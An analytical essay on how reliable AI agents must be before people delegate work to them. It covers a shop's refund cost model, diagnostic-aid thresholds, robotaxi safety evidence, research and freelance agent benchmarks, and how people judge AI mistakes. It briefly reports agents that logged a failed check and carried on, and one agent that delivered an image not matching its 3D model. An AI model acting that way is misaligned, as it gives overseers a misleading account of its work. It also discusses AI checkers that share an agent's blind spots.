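L is an average over all uncaught errors, so a few expensive ones can account for most of it. If one error in a thousand costs $50,000, perhaps because the agent sends a file of customer records to a stranger, L rises from $36 to about $86 and the threshold for live mode rises from 0.90 to 0.96. The manager might easily miss this in a trial. An agent that is 95% correct makes about a hundred errors in two thousand cases, so a four-week trial would have about a two-in-three chance of including no $50,000 error. Using an average also assumes that the shop can absorb the loss and carry on. For losses it can't absorb, Rabanser and colleagues take a better approach by treating safety as a hard constraint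 that good performance elsewhere can't offset.

Correlation between errors doesn't change the average saving as long as each error costs the same, but errors often cost more when they occur together. A hundred wrong refunds on the morning after the returns policy changes could overwhelm the clerks who have to fix them, while the same number spread over a week would be a nuisance.

An agent and its checker can also make correlated errors. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that when agents use each other's outputs, one may accept another's mistake as a premise, and the resulting failures are hard to detect or trace. Suppose the shop uses a second agent as the reviewer, and it catches 90% of the mistakes that staff plant in a test. If it shares the first agent's blind spots, it may catch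 only half of the real ones. At the same $1 a review, draft mode would then pay only if the first agent's reliability were at least 0.86, while the manager would believe that 0.61 was enough.

A human checker's catch rate may fall as the agent improves. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people verified an automated aid's recommendations less often when the aid was more accurate. A manager who measured the clerk's share d when the agent was bad may therefore overestimate it once the agent is good.

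Finally, the model puts every case in the same mode, which can waste money. Suppose the agent is 98% correct on nine-tenths of the requests and 70% correct on the rest, which all involve gift cards. Its overall rate is just over 95%, so under the model, draft mode is the best choice for everything, with an average saving of $2.64. Running only the gift-card cases in draft mode and the others live raises the manager's average saving to $2.95.

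### The 70% figure for diagnostic aids

Psychologists have run experiments to find how reliable a diagnostic aid must be before it helps. A diagnostic aid is a program that examines the same information as its user and gives a verdict, such as whether a suitcase contains a weapon. The best-known result, from Wickens and Dixon (2007), is that the aid has to be right about 70% of the time.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes how Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability at which an imperfect aid starts to help. They collected 16 studies in which people did a task with and without such an aid, and scored each of 35 comparisons by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse. A line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

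Rein and colleagues redid this analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted to know whether a tool that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to display more prominently. They kept nine of the sixteen studies, added three, and replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how much the aid changed performance relative to the spread of the data. Their line crossed zero at 0.65, close to the earlier figure, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72.

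That interval is too wide to be very useful as a standard, and the individual results vary even more. Aids that were 64% reliable worsened the performance of people operating simulated drones by up to 0.78 standard deviations, while a 67% reliable aid improved performance in a visual search task by about 3 standard deviations. All nine negative results came from two studies of simulated flying, in which the measured task was a secondary one. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effect size, and the task seems to have mattered at least as much.

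*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...* (2007) suggests that a poor aid can make people perform worse than they would alone because they may keep depending on it after its reliability has dropped below about 0.75. People can also make too little use of a good aid, and so get only part of the gain its reliability makes possible. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer, but they did little better than the least efficient models of teamwork predicted. Pairs of people combined their judgements more efficiently.

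Reliability also depends on which cases the evaluator counts. The air traffic tool was well above the threshold when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair of aircraft that it correctly ignored, but below it when they gave no such credit. One aid in their collection was 95% reliable even though it caught only 40% of the events it was supposed to detect, because the events were rare. Similarly, if most requests at the shop are trivial, the refund agent may reach 95% overall while getting most of the difficult ones wrong.

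None of this supports letting an agent act alone at 70% reliability. Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the raw information and knew the aid was imperfect, which resembles draft mode with an attentive clerk. In live mode, with the amounts used above, a 70% reliable agent would lose the shop $8 per case on average.

### Failure targets in engineering

Engineers who build safety-critical systems work to much stricter reliability targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the FAA's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety systems, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

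These figures count only catastrophic or dangerous failures and use different units from an agent's 90%, so they don't show that the agent is thousands of times too unreliable. An aircraft can have a broken reading light on every flight and still meet the FAA's target. The comparable figure for the refund agent would be something like the rate at which it exposes customer records.

Princeton University suggests that AI agents need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% to work unattended where failure could damage critical infrastructure or cause catastrophic harm to the public. It added in March 2026 that no current agent came close. Under the formula for live mode, a threshold of 99.9% makes economic sense when an error costs 999 times what a correct case saves, and a threshold of 99.999% when an error costs about 100,000 times that saving. If a correct case saves $4, the corresponding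 losses are about $4,000 and $400,000 per error. An agent with access to a power grid might cause losses that large, but a refund desk with an average loss of $36 would forgo years of savings if it waited for the same standard.

The Princeton response also recommends different thresholds for different uses, such as a higher standard of consistency and safety for a customer-service agent that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. This fits the model, since the payments agent has a larger L and probably a less attentive checker.

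### What people demand of self-driving cars

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Their first survey had 1,745 usable responses from a nationally representative sample. Half the respondents gave the minimum safety they would accept from a self-driving taxi, and half from a human ride-hailing driver, on a scale from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents).

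Only 11% of respondents would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. At the 75%-safer and 90%-safer levels, respondents were more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car.

Shariff and colleagues think part of the reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves more highly also demanded a safer car. In the shop example, this is like comparing the agent with a clerk who almost never makes a mistake. If people really drove that well, it would be reasonable for them to refuse a car that was only 10% safer than average.

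But a third study, with 1,925 participants, casts doubt on this explanation. The researchers told half of them that most people wrongly consider themselves better than average, and gave driving as an example. This lowered participants' ratings of their own safety from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for human drivers but had no significant effect on the standard for self-driving cars. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Overconfidence may explain much of the standard people set for other drivers, but it doesn't seem to explain why they set a higher one for self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person.

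The exact numbers may be unreliable. Respondents were imagining cars that most of them had never ridden in, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could differ substantially. The second survey was also confusingly worded. It explained safety as a percentage reduction in the risk of death, then asked for the percentage of drivers that the car should outperform. A car that is safer than 75% of drivers is not necessarily 75% safer than the average driver.

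The extra demand is also not clearly a mistake. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working, but also a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants chose the less effective one. Someone who feels this way about self-driving cars may understand the statistics but consider a death caused by the car worse than a death caused by a driver, which the model represents as a larger L.

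Waiting for a more reliable agent can also do harm. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, partly because the cars would improve faster once they were on the road. The estimate depends on people agreeing to use the cars, and the surveys suggest that many would refuse.

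### Proving that an agent is above the threshold

Whatever threshold the manager picks, she needs evidence that the agent exceeds it. The simplest test is to run the agent on n independent cases and see whether it gets them all right. If its true success rate is R, the chance of a perfect run is Rⁿ. If the agent passes, she can reject any R for which Rⁿ is below 5%. The smallest remaining R is a lower limit on the agent's success rate with 95% confidence.

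For a small failure rate f, the chance of no failures in n trials is approximately e^(−fn), which equals 5% when fn is about 3. If an agent completes n trials without failing, the manager can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. She needs 99 clean runs to show a success rate of 97%, and 299 to show 99%. Each additional nine takes about ten times as many runs, so 99.9% requires about 3,000 and 99.999% about 300,000.

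Even an agent that is right 99.9% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one mistake in 299 cases. If it makes just one, the manager can continue the test but needs 473 cases in total to support the same claim.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars do sometimes kill people, but their death rate really is 20% lower than that of human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing it.

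Injuries and crashes are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. If no injuries were reported, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers. Fleets have only recently reached the larger distances. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. That is still too few for the company to report fatal crashes separately.

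Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish that self-driving cars are safe by test-driving alone before selling them. They recommend simulations and other kinds of testing, pilot programmes, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

The shop is in a much easier position, because refunds are frequent and most mistakes are cheap. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 98%, and the manager wants to show it is above the 97% needed for live mode. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 1,240 cases would give her an 80% chance of showing this, and her shop handles that many in less than a week. She can collect them in draft mode, which already saves money at that accuracy.

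However, she only learns about the errors her clerks notice. If they catch half, an agent that is 94% correct will appear 97% correct. Subtle errors therefore make an agent look better in testing and cost more to use. She could have a second clerk work a sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers, but this costs more than an ordinary review.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Three hundred clean runs are weaker evidence of 99% reliability if they consist of thirty requests repeated ten times each, because an agent that always fails on certain kinds of request could pass all thirty and still get nearly one request in ten wrong. Even three hundred different requests don't show how the agent will handle Christmas returns if they all come from the quiet weeks of February.

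## Whether reliability in one domain can replace general capability

The manager's trial only shows how well the agent handles refunds, however long it lasts. The same agent may be very bad at geography, chess problems or giving directions to the warehouse. One view is that this needn't worry her, because she will only use it for refunds. If that is right, reliability in a narrow domain can replace general capability, and the shop can safely delegate refunds to an agent that is very bad at nearly everything else.

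### The substitution argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who delegates a task needs good results only on that task.
2. The delegated tasks form a domain that someone can describe and test.
3. The agent stays inside that domain, or stops when it reaches the edge.
4. Therefore, weakness outside the domain doesn't matter.

Many useful machines are reliable in one domain without being capable outside it. People trust a pocket calculator to do long division even though it can't read a bus timetable. Its keys accept only numbers and operations, so users can rarely take it outside its domain, and when they do, for example by dividing by zero, it shows an error. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) gives the example of statistical models that estimate credit risk, which often do so better than people but are no use for anything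 else.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system with modest capabilities can be highly reliable within its own limits. They note that the FAA requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, and that the US nuclear regulator sets response times for the digital computers in reactors.

Makers of self-driving cars also set explicit limits, known as the operational design domain, on the conditions in which they intend a car to drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo's robotaxis drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A car's inability to handle a snow-covered farm track doesn't affect a passenger in Phoenix, provided the car never drives on one.

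The first premise is almost trivially true for the person delegating, but other people may need more from the agent than she does. Whether it holds also depends on what the agent can access. Unlike a calculator, which can't delete anything, a refund agent with full access to the customer database can do damage that has nothing to do with refunds. The manager can deal with much of this risk by limiting the agent's permissions. The other two premises are harder to ensure.

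### Rare cases inside the domain

A man writes to a shop that his mother has died and that he wants to return a coat she ordered just before. The account is in her name, and the bank has closed her card. The shop's AI agent is required to confirm the account holder's identity before it accesses the account, so it replies that his mother will need to contact the shop herself.

This refund request is within the agent's domain, and the agent followed its instructions. The error is still unreasonable, because no sensible clerk would send that reply. The agent failed to use knowledge that a clerk has and that has little to do with refunds: the dead don't answer email, relatives settle their affairs, and a grieving son deserves some tact.

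The manager can add a rule about deaths. The following week she may need one for a divorced couple who both claim the same refund, and then one for a ten-year-old who used his father's card. Suppose there are 200 kinds of odd request, and each turns up once in 10,000 requests. Together they are 2% of requests, or 40 a week. A trial of 1,240 cases, which was long enough to show that a 98% reliable agent exceeds the threshold for live mode, would include about 25 of them. The manager might then notice that the agent handles odd requests badly. But about 177 of the 200 kinds wouldn't appear at all, so she couldn't write a rule for each kind.

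She could define the domain more narrowly, for instance as refunds under $50 for damaged goods when the account holder personally writes within 30 days. That domain is much easier to test, but a person or system then has to decide which requests belong to it.

Standard agent tests tend not to cover the problem. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of professional digital work and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They concluded that even high scores wouldn't imply agents could take over whole digital professions.

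### Recognising an unusual case

An agent doesn't have to resolve every odd request if it can recognise one and pass it to a clerk. Suppose the agent gets 99% of ordinary requests right but only 30% of the 40 unusual ones, and that a mistake on an unusual request costs the shop $400, perhaps because it leads to a legal complaint. A mistake on an ordinary request still costs $36, a correct decision still saves $4, and a request that goes to a clerk saves nothing. In live mode, the shop's weekly saving depends heavily on what the agent passes on:

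| Unusual requests passed to a clerk | Ordinary requests passed to a clerk | Weekly saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | −$4,096 |
| 50% | 5% | $1,127 |
| 90% | 5% | $5,588 |

If the agent decided every request itself, the shop would lose about $4,000 a week, even though the agent would be right 97.6% of the time, which looks good enough for live mode. If it hands off 5% of ordinary requests, it has to recognise about 40% of the unusual ones for live mode to break even.

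The agent's stated confidence probably wouldn't be enough to do this. The best discrimination score Rabanser and colleagues found was 0.75. If an agent's confidence in its correct and incorrect decisions follows two bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the mistakes at that score would also send more than 60% of the correct decisions to the clerks. Agents also have to act on what they notice. In the factory tests of Peng and colleagues, agents sometimes recorded a failed check and carried on.

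Fraud makes unusual cases harder to recognize, because the customer is trying to make them look ordinary. Someone might forge a courier's receipt as proof that he returned a $480 coffee machine, choosing a price just below the $500 limit. If it works, he'll do it again and tell his friends, so the agent's success rate in the trial doesn't predict how it will do against him. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests. The shop doesn't have to rely on the agent to detect this forgery, because it can look up the tracking number with the courier before paying the refund. The same check would protect the shop if a clerk missed the forgery.

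A policy change causes a different problem. If the shop extends its returns window from 30 days to 60, an agent that reads the current policy may apply the new limit correctly, but the manager tested it under the old one. The agent can't be expected to know that her evidence is out of date, so someone at the shop has to notice and run the trial again, however much general knowledge the agent has.

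Hasan and colleagues argue that when software becomes simpler to use, the complexity usually moves to other people in the organisation. A narrow agent similarly shifts work to staff, who have to write down the limits of its domain, keep them up to date and handle whatever falls outside them. The shop can manage with a narrow agent partly because its clerks have the general capability the agent lacks.

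### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are a good test of the argument, because their makers have limited where they drive and recorded how often they crash. Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It reports that in 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

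These are the company's own calculations, but they aren't the only evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96%.

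Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with only human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from newer cars. Some of this research is a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, so it isn't fully independent either.

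The record is also stronger for some parts of the domain than for others. About 89% of the miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and only 8.6 million from Atlanta. If human drivers have serious crashes at the same rate in all of Waymo's cities, they would have about two in that distance, and cars no safer than human drivers would have a 16% chance of having none. The evidence about serious injuries in Atlanta therefore has to come mostly from other cities, which is reasonable only if driving in those cities is similar enough to driving in Atlanta.

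Despite this record, robotaxis make mistakes that would look foolish in a human driver. A 2024 article from The Verge lists self-driving cars that drove into construction zones, blocked ambulances and ran red lights. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which American learner drivers know not to do. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them.

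Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

The cars recognised an unusual situation and stopped, which is roughly what the substitution argument requires. But a car stopped in a junction is a hazard and an obstruction, whereas leaving a refund for a clerk to handle usually does no harm. Unusual cases also tend to arrive together, so a support desk with enough staff for an ordinary Saturday may have far too few when half the city's lights go out.

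The good crash record still counts despite these failures, because a car can pass a school bus or block a fire engine without hitting anyone. A passenger who mainly wants to arrive uninjured has good reason to choose the robotaxi, even if it sometimes makes mistakes that a learner driver wouldn't. The fire brigade has less reason to be satisfied, because it needs the road clear and never agreed to delegate anything.

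Human drivers also show that general capability doesn't guarantee reliability. Nearly all of them know what a school bus is and could work out what to do at a dark junction, yet they crash far more often per mile than Waymo's cars, at least on the roads where both drive. Drivers who know what to do can still crash because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

### Engineering without research judgement

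In driving, the goal is fairly clear and most journeys resemble earlier ones, which is much less true of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model has changed.

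Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing credit, and web access. The human researchers hadn't yet published their work, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged their computing set-up, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset finished papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no such signal could work after a few had failed.

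Kirgis and colleagues attribute the result largely to poor judgement. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, on the basis of tests too small to settle the matter, and neither spent half of its credit. The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking the research.

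A laboratory that had tested such an agent only on engineering would have seen an excellent record, but would be wrong to infer that the agent could run a project. Engineering and research judgement were parts of the same piece of work here, so the agents weren't being used in a distant field. But the results make quite a good case for delegating the engineering alone, with a researcher choosing the direction and judging the evidence. The agents also reported candidly that their own reviews still came out as "Weak Reject", and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented data.

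Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions themselves. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, showed nearly all the same weaknesses, so one poor scaffold is unlikely to explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

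They also asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Of the eleven who answered the question about failures, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Even people who study agents for a living couldn't reliably predict which parts of the job the agents could handle.

### Freelance projects

Results are similar across a wider range of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis, most of them from freelancers who had done the work for clients. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

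At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The models account for only part of the rise, because the newer agents also had better scaffolds, a second agent that criticised their drafts, and budgets of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30.

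An agent that scores 15.8% across all fields may be much more reliable in a few of them. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the early agents succeeded mostly in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. A company that only needs vocals separated from a backing track might do well with an agent that fails most architecture projects. But the company would have to test this itself, because an overall score doesn't show how reliable an agent is at any one kind of work.

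The company would also find it hard to guess where the agent's domain ends. On these projects, the agents' success rate didn't fall as the work took professionals longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. A rule such as "give the agent only short jobs" would therefore be of little use. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks are harder for agents when they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety accepts this assumption for fields such as coding, but not for this mixture of work.

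The Center's attempt to automate grading shows another way a domain can shift. It built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the agents in nearly the right order.

The judge was doing the same task on a different kind of work. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model, and only someone who opened the model would discover that the picture wasn't of that model. The shop could have the same problem if it tests a checking program on one agent's mistakes and then switches to a better agent, even though both agents only handle refunds.

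Newer agents do better on professional tasks whose results are easier to verify. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 such tasks from 55 sub-industries, the best agent passes 45.9%. This score isn't comparable with the freelance index, which uses different tasks and models, but an agent that fails more than half of these tasks is still far from general competence at professional work.

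### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One could also argue the reverse, that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. Hasan and colleagues describe a case that gives this some support. BloombergGPT, a language model trained mainly on financial material, did better on financial tasks than more general models of the time, such as GPT-3. GPT-4, a more complex general model, later beat it on specialist financial tasks and also did well in many other fields.

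Rabanser and colleagues consider this objection and accept it for a perfect agent. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting complete confidence. They compare it to a perfectly accurate classifier, which can't treat one group worse than another because it makes no mistakes. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that benchmarks will keep getting harder as agents improve. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are and how well they cope with small changes.

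The accuracy at which a separate measure of reliability stops adding much depends on which part of reliability is being measured. Outcome consistency is an average of squares, which can't be smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with an overall success rate of a must score at least (2a − 1)². That minimum rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, where measuring consistency separately adds very little.

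A high success rate limits how inconsistent an agent can be, but not how much harm its remaining mistakes do. As agents become more capable, measuring consistency could therefore become pointless long before it is safe to stop measuring the severity of mistakes.

The point about harder benchmarks is a weak reply for the shop, because refunds don't get harder when researchers write a harder test. If an agent eventually gets 99.99% of real requests right and its rare mistakes cost little, the manager can reasonably stop worrying about its consistency. The reply works better for organisations that give a better agent harder work, since they may never get near-perfect results.

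The results by model size give the redundancy claim mixed support. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, which counts against the expectation that reliability improves with capability. But Rabanser and colleagues also found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size, and that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their accuracy had improved more than their reliability.

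### Tasks that suit each view

Reliability in a narrow domain is enough when requests take a limited range of forms, something other than the agent can verify the result, and pausing does little harm. A claim for a lost parcel worth less than $50 nearly meets these conditions, because the courier's records show whether the parcel arrived and the customer can wait a day if the agent is unsure. The manager can bring the job closer to these conditions by redesigning it. If customers choose an order and a reason from a form, the agent sees far fewer surprises than it would in free-text email. The man whose mother has died won't find a reason that fits, so the form can send him to a clerk without relying on the agent to recognise that his case is unusual.

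General capability matters more when part of the job is working out what the problem is, as in handling emailed complaints, running research projects, or designing for a client who can't quite say what she wants. An agent's good record on the individual steps of such a job is weak evidence that it can do the whole job, so it makes sense to delegate the steps and have a person decide the direction.

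Driving lies in between, because most of a journey is routine but a few moments require wider knowledge. A robotaxi company can supply some of that knowledge through remote staff, as long as it has enough of them to handle events such as a power cut, when many cars may need help at once.

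## Why people infer so much from a mistake on an easy task

The shop's manager can test her agent on more than a thousand refunds before deciding how far to trust it, but most people who deal with an agent see only a few of its decisions and have to guess how good the others are. If one of those few is a foolish mistake, they may well conclude that the agent is bad at the whole job. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) attribute this to a way of reasoning that works well for judging people but can mislead when applied to machines.

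### One ability and one order of difficulty

Suppose a new clerk gets a very simple refund wrong, for one kettle bought last week on one credit card. His manager will conclude that he is probably bad at refunds in general, because almost any good clerk would get this one right. She is assuming that each clerk has a general level of skill at refunds, and that refunds rank from easy to hard in roughly the same order for everyone. She learns much less if he fails on a return with a gift card, a discount code and a foreign credit card, because good clerks get that wrong too.

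Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose she starts out thinking the clerk is equally likely to be able or weak, and that the two kinds of clerk fail at these invented rates:

| Refund | Able clerk fails | Weak clerk fails | Belief that he is able, after a failure | Belief that he is able, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 30% | 6% | 58% |
| Hard | 40% | 90% | 31% | 86% |

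If she starts with even odds that the clerk is able, an easy failure lowers that probability to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%. A weak clerk is 15 times as likely as an able one to fail the easy refund, but only 2.25 times as likely to fail the hard one. Failing an easy refund therefore makes her more pessimistic even about hard refunds than failing a hard one does. Before seeing any of his work, she would have given him a 35% chance of getting a hard refund right. That chance falls to 25% after he fails a hard one and to 13% after he fails an easy one.

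Dreyfuss and Raux call this way of thinking the Ability Model. An agent's chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the task's difficulty. As tasks get harder, the ratio of the able agent's success rate to the weak agent's must also rise (from 1.4 to 6 in the table), and the ratio of the weak agent's failure rate to the able agent's must fall (from 15 to 2.25). Their paper prints the inequality for failures the other way round, but this seems to be a slip, since their prediction about easy failures holds only if the ratio falls. Many exam boards score students with models of this kind, known as item response theory models.

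### Applying the human order to an AI

Human projection is the assumption that what is easy, hard or similar for people is so for an AI system too. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for full projection. They derive this from a person who starts with human difficulty as a best guess and then gets some noisy information about what the AI finds hard. The noisier that information, the larger λ is, so people who know little about an AI will project more.

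If the difficulty of a task for humans doesn't predict whether an AI will fail at it, failures on easy and hard tasks should lower belief in the AI's ability equally. Suppose an able agent fails 21% of refunds and a weak one fails 60%, regardless of how hard a clerk would find them. Someone who starts out 50% confident that an agent is able should be 26% confident after seeing it fail once, whether the refund was easy or hard. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the agent will instead be 6% confident after an easy failure, which is far too low, and 31% confident after a hard one, which is slightly too high.

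### What people expected of ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults in an online sample who got it wrong, then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, and people got 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so it did worse than people on the easiest problems and much better on the hardest.

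That profile is out of date, and not every model fit it even then. In the same test, Google's Bard was clearly less accurate on problems that people found harder. Its success rate was roughly 25 percentage points lower on problems that 80% of people got wrong than on problems that everybody solved. GPT-4's accuracy declined slightly as problems got harder for people. The estimate for ChatGPT is too imprecise to rule out a correlation almost as strong as Bard's.

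In the first experiment, 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen person had solved each of ten problems, and 911 others predicted the same for ChatGPT. Participants first attempted each problem themselves, and they earned more for accurate predictions. Those predicting for ChatGPT expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, overrating it on the easy ones and underrating it on the hard ones.

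As tasks got harder, predictions for people fell about twice as steeply as predictions for ChatGPT. Participants may have only partly based their predictions for ChatGPT on how hard the tasks are for people, or they may have thought ChatGPT was better at maths. To separate these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about people. These participants' predictions for people fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as the predictions for ChatGPT, which suggests that a higher opinion of ChatGPT accounts for much of the gap.

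The participants' rule was wrong for ChatGPT but would have worked better for Bard, whose success rate fell with difficulty at about the rate they expected of ChatGPT. They would still have overrated Bard overall. Few people can know which of two chatbots performs more like a human as tasks get harder, so it is hard to call the rule itself unreasonable.

In the second part of the experiment, 231 participants judged people and 809 judged ChatGPT. Each participant predicted performance on one hard problem, learned whether the same person or ChatGPT had solved a different problem, and then predicted again. Based on the fitted slopes, a failure on an easy problem lowered the prediction for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. For people, the difference was about 11 points, close to the 12 points in the refund example.

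Failures on easy tasks therefore had a modest effect on opinions of ChatGPT, and a 2026 experiment found no significant effect. The researchers replaced participants who failed a comprehension question, and more participants failed it after seeing ChatGPT fail, so this result also comes from a somewhat more selected group.

Successes had a larger effect. Solving a hard problem raised participants' prediction for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalise directly between similar tasks. Participants always predicted performance on a hard problem, which was more similar to a success on a hard problem than to a failure on an easy one.

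### Why partial delegation doesn't last

One surprising mistake may do little harm if the person keeps watching and corrects their judgment of the agent, so Dreyfuss and Raux model someone who sees many results. In the shop example, the manager can give each type of refund, easy or hard, to the clerks or to the agent. She knows how able her clerks are, sees every success and failure, and fully projects human difficulty onto the agent. Dreyfuss and Raux look for an equilibrium, in which she makes the best choice given her belief about the agent's ability, and that belief is the one that best fits the results her choice produces.

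They prove that using the agent for only one type of task is never an equilibrium, even when it is the most profitable choice. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the manager settles on giving the agent only the hard refunds. She then sees its results only on hard refunds, and exactly one level of ability fits its success rate there.
2. She would keep this arrangement only if the agent did better than the clerks, so she must believe that its ability is higher than theirs.
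3. In her model, an agent with higher ability is better at every refund. She should therefore give it the easy refunds too, which contradicts the assumption that she had settled.

If the agent does worse than the clerks on hard refunds, she takes those away as well. For the same reason, she would not give it only the easy ones.

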